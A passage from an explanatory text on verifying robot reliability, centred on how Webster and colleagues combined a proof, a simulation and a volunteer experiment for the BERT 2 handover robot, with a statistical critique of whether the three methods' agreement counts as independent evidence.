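Before any tests of the new version, the figure in the middle column would be 11%, because the stated beliefs allow an 11% chance that it fails every time. A few tests without a failure make that very unlikely. The figure then stops falling at 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better.

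The table shows what an assessor should expect under the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the stated ones. Its figures are not comparable with the 3/*n* limit, which uses no beliefs about either version and would be 0.03% after 10,000 clean tests.

The last column is the best numerical argument for combining proof with testing. A proof can give grounds for thinking that a program has no faults, which tests alone can't do. In this example, allowing for that possibility makes the figure after 10,000 clean tests 27 times lower. The argument applies to a program that decides when to open a gripper, but not to the gripper itself, because nobody could reasonably believe that a mechanical hand will never drop anything.

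### Looking for failures on purpose

Situations that make a robot fail are rare in ordinary use, so engineers create them deliberately or use software to find them, as with the layouts that make a drone fail.

To estimate the failure rate in use, engineers have to multiply the share of failures in such a search by how often the tested conditions occur. Suppose the robot fails in 30 out of 300 tests with gloves, and workers wear gloves in 0.2% of handovers. Multiplying the 10% failure rate by 0.2% gives 1 failure with gloves in every 5,000 handovers. If the engineers don't know how common gloves are, they have still found a fault to fix.

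*Coverage* measures how much the tests reached, such as which requirements they triggered or which parts of the program they ran. For BERT 2's simulator, a model checker first worked out a sequence of human actions that should trigger a given requirement. A sequence might be signalling to the robot, waiting, and then looking at the leg and pulling. Other software then chose details at random, such as the force of the pull. Monitors counted how often each requirement was triggered.

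Low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the robot rarely fails, because a situation counts as covered after one passed test. With 95% confidence, that test shows only that the robot fails in that situation less than 95% of the time.

### How three methods came to agree about BERT 2

Webster and colleagues applied a proof, a simulation and a physical experiment to the same handover. They wanted to know whether BERT 2 met its target of completing 95% of handovers in a factory or its target of 60% in a research laboratory.

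They began with the formal model, which assumes that the person always does everything right and each sensor is right 95% of the time. The model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. For example, if the sensors miss a ready person one time in ten, and each reading is independent, they miss twice in a row only one time in a hundred.

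The simulator ran the robot's real control program, and only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. In early runs, the researchers saw the robot sometimes drop the table leg while picking it up or carrying it, a possibility the formal model did not include.

The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times without a person, and it dropped the leg three times. The model should therefore have included drops, and drops were far too common in the simulator. Both methods still gave a success rate of at least 60%, so the researchers judged an experiment with people worth the effort.

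Ten adults took part. Eight of them were roboticists, robotics students or, in one case, a robotics entrepreneur. Each received instructions and practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, which took between three and six attempts. They then did ten handovers each, and were told to try to succeed. The robot completed 88 of the 100. There were three causes of failure:

- In seven handovers, the person pulled more gently than usual and the robot didn't register the pull.
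- In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the leg and so misjudged where the person's hand was in relation to it.
- In two, the robot dropped the leg.

The researchers then revised the simulator. They replaced default values for the objects' weight and surface with more realistic ones and made the simulated tracking system lose track of the leg in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the robot missed about as many pulls as in the experiment. In the revised simulator, the robot completed 439 of 500 handovers, or 87.8%.

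In one of those 500 runs, the control program crashed because the software that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time and the program had no way of handling this. The crash may have happened only because the simulation overloaded the computer, but the researchers added it to the formal model as a precaution, along with the failures from the experiment.

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
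|---|---|
| Sensor errors estimated, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Sensor errors measured, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor read once per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped legs added, at 2% | 88.2% |
| Crashes added, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

The third row made the largest difference. The experiment had measured how many handovers a sensor error spoiled, but the model treated the result as the error rate of a single reading, so the robot got many more chances in the model than in the laboratory. A person who pulls too gently will probably still be doing so a moment later, so another reading may not help.

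Webster and colleagues reported an average of 87.9% ± 0.1% across the three methods. They concluded that BERT 2 meets the 60% target but misses the 95% target, and that the agreement between the methods justifies more confidence in this conclusion than any one method would.

### Is the agreement independent evidence?

The final figure from the formal model is almost exactly what anyone would get by multiplying the measured rates together. In the experiment, the robot kept hold of the leg 98 times. Of those 98 handovers, it registered the pull in 91 and located the hand correctly in 95. Including the 2% of dropped legs and the 0.2% of crashes gives

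91/98 × 95/98 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.8804

The model checker also gave 0.8804, and the two figures agree to nine decimal places. The team put the experiment's 12 failures in 100 into the model and got back a failure rate of 12%. This confirms that they entered the numbers correctly and that the model combines them sensibly, but it isn't a second measurement of how often BERT 2 succeeds. If the robot had failed 20 times in the experiment, the same revisions would have produced a model with a success rate of about 80%.

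The simulator is only slightly more independent, because the researchers adjusted it until its errors resembled those in the experiment. Some of the remaining differences also cancelled out, since the simulated robot missed fewer pulls than the real one (6.5% against 7.1%) but misjudged the hand's position more often (4.2% against 3.1%). Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match in the overall rate makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

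Only the figures from before the experiment, 100% and 80%, counted as predictions. The first was 12 points too high and the second was 8 points too low.

The "plus or minus 0.1%" measures how far apart the three final figures are. It doesn't measure how far they might all be from BERT 2's true success rate. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a range of 80.0% to 93.6% for 88 successes in 100 independent attempts. The other two figures can't narrow this range, because both depend on the same 100 attempts.

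### Do the verdicts survive?

The attempts may not have been independent either, since each person made ten of them. The ten people succeeded 9, 10, 8, 7, 9, 10, 10, 6, 9 and 10 times. The variance of these scores is nearly twice what it would be if everyone had the same 88% chance each time. Luck alone would produce a spread this wide in about one experiment in 20. Most failures involved a gentle pull, and some people may habitually pull more gently than others, which could explain the differences between their scores.

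Webster and colleagues found no effect of practice or of experience with robots, but they didn't test whether individuals differed. If each person counts as one observation, the average of the ten scores has a range of about 78% to 98%, but ten people are too few for this range to be reliable. *HolidayFactory 1.0* similarly warns about methods that allow for dependence between results when there are only a few separate runs.

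The conclusion about the 60% target still holds, because even the lowest of these limits is 78% and the worst individual score was six out of ten. That conclusion applies to people like the volunteers, who had practised, wanted the handover to work and mostly knew about robots.

BERT 2 probably misses the 95% target, and a factory would have no grounds for assuming that it meets it. If the attempts were independent, a robot that met the target would succeed in 88 or fewer of 100 attempts only about 0.4% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that BERT 2 falls short. If success varies from person to person, the evidence is weaker, because the range of plausible success rates extends above 95%. The three matching figures don't make the conclusion any more certain than the experiment did.

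### The requirement that nobody tested

The agreement concerns only how often handovers succeed. The evidence for BERT 2's other requirements was much patchier, as the number of tests that triggered each one shows.

| Requirement | Physical tests | Broken | Simulated tests | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over if the person is not ready | 0 | – | 53 | 0 |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 98 | 10 | 446 | 0 |
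| Reach a decision in time | 93 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Start at restricted speed | 98 | 20 | 500 | 63 |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | 90 | 0 | 0 | – |

In several rows, one method covered something that another had missed. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, but the real volunteers did. The crash, which broke the requirement to decide in time, occurred in the simulation but never in the experiment. Both kinds of test showed the robot starting too fast, which the model checker could not have found because the formal model does not include speed.

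The first row is the most worrying, because letting go too early is the main danger in a handover. The volunteers in the experiment and the simulated person were ready every time. The simulation's monitors used the sensor readings to determine whether the person was ready, so in the 53 tests in that row, the person was ready but the sensors failed to register it. No test included a person who was looking away or had not taken hold of the leg.

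The model checker gave a probability of 100% that BERT 2 obeys this requirement, its most important safety requirement. That result depends on the model's assumption that the sensors never report an unready person as ready. The researchers set this error rate to zero because the experiment had produced no such errors, but everyone in the experiment was ready, so it couldn't have produced any and didn't measure the rate.

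### When a proof and a test disagree

A single genuine failure refutes a claim that a robot never does something, however good the proof is. Engineers should first check that the failure was genuine, because the test's sensors or monitors may be wrong. They can then look for the cause in the specification, the model, the assumptions, and the code or tools.

If the model checker finds a failure that no test has shown, the engineers can try to reproduce the sequence of events in its counterexample, first in the simulator and then, if it is safe, on the robot. If the sequence can't happen in reality, the model is too crude. Otherwise, the tests were too few or too alike to reveal the failure.

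Sometimes a team runs out of time before it can explain a disagreement. Webster and colleagues suggest that if three methods give 92%, 98% and 93%, the team can at least say the reliability is 92% or more. This is safer than taking the average, but 92% isn't a true lower limit, because each figure has its own margin of error and all the methods may leave out the same problem. If BERT 2's first simulator had dropped the leg as rarely as the real robot did, the two figures available before the experiment would have been 100% and about 97%, and even the lower one would have been 9 points above the result with people.

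Engineers can also check for disagreements after the robot goes into service. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use the same description of the surroundings for both proof and monitoring. Their example is a cruise control program that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.

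These facts can combine in 16 ways. If the engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once, the model checker has to consider only 12. But a program that crashes when a driver presses both would then pass the check. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also turn the assumption into a runtime monitor, which signals that the car has left the conditions covered by the proof if a real driver presses both pedals. During testing, developers can use this signal to correct the model. On the road, it can trigger a backup system.

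For BERT 2, a similar monitor could have checked each sensor reading against the model's assumption that an unready person never appears ready. It would have needed another source of information, such as a second camera, to determine whether the person was actually ready.

### What fresh data would add

The strongest reason to combine methods is that disagreements between them expose mistakes, as they did in BERT 2's first model and simulator. Agreement is also valuable, but only if researchers use a method to make a prediction before they see the result.

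The revised model can make such predictions because it separates the causes of failure. If the engineers made the robot detect every pull and changed nothing else, the success rate should rise to 95/98 × 0.98 × 0.998, or 94.8%, still just short of the factory target. If they also fixed the tracking of the leg, it should rise to 97.8%. The team could write down these figures, make the repairs and test the robot with new volunteers. Unlike the match with the old data, a match with the new results would be evidence that the model is right about the causes of failure.

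The repaired robot would have to complete 59 out of 59 handovers to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 95% target. With one failure, it would need 92 out of 93, and with two, 122 out of 124. A different person should make each attempt, so that one person's habits don't affect several results.

The developers should also be unable to prepare for the new conditions. Gläßer and colleagues ensure this by generating the arrangements of doors and drawers at the time of the test. For a handover, a program could choose the leg's position and the volunteer's instructions just before each attempt.

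Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests needed, even if its results aren't counted as separate evidence. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some tests twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. If the robot succeeds in 84 of 100 scenes and the simulator gives 90 successes in the same scenes, the simulator overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points. A simulated success rate of 92% in thousands of further scenes would then be corrected to 86%.

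When the simulated and real robots tend to fail in the same scenes, this estimate has a narrower range than the physical tests alone would give. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer physical tests this way. If the simulator is a poor match, the range is still valid, but the extra simulations don't narrow it. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) adapts a related method so that the range stays valid no matter when the testers stop.

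This method would be harder to use for a handover, because the simulator would have to copy how each volunteer pulled. Webster and colleagues couldn't recover the pattern of force from their recordings. A force sensor in the table leg would solve that problem.

More successful handovers would not test the main safety requirement. To test it, volunteers would need to do things the original volunteers never did, such as looking away or brushing the leg with a sleeve, with a soft surface underneath in case the robot lets go. If 300 different people each did this once and the robot never released the leg, we could be 95% confident that it wrongly lets go in less than about 1% of such cases.
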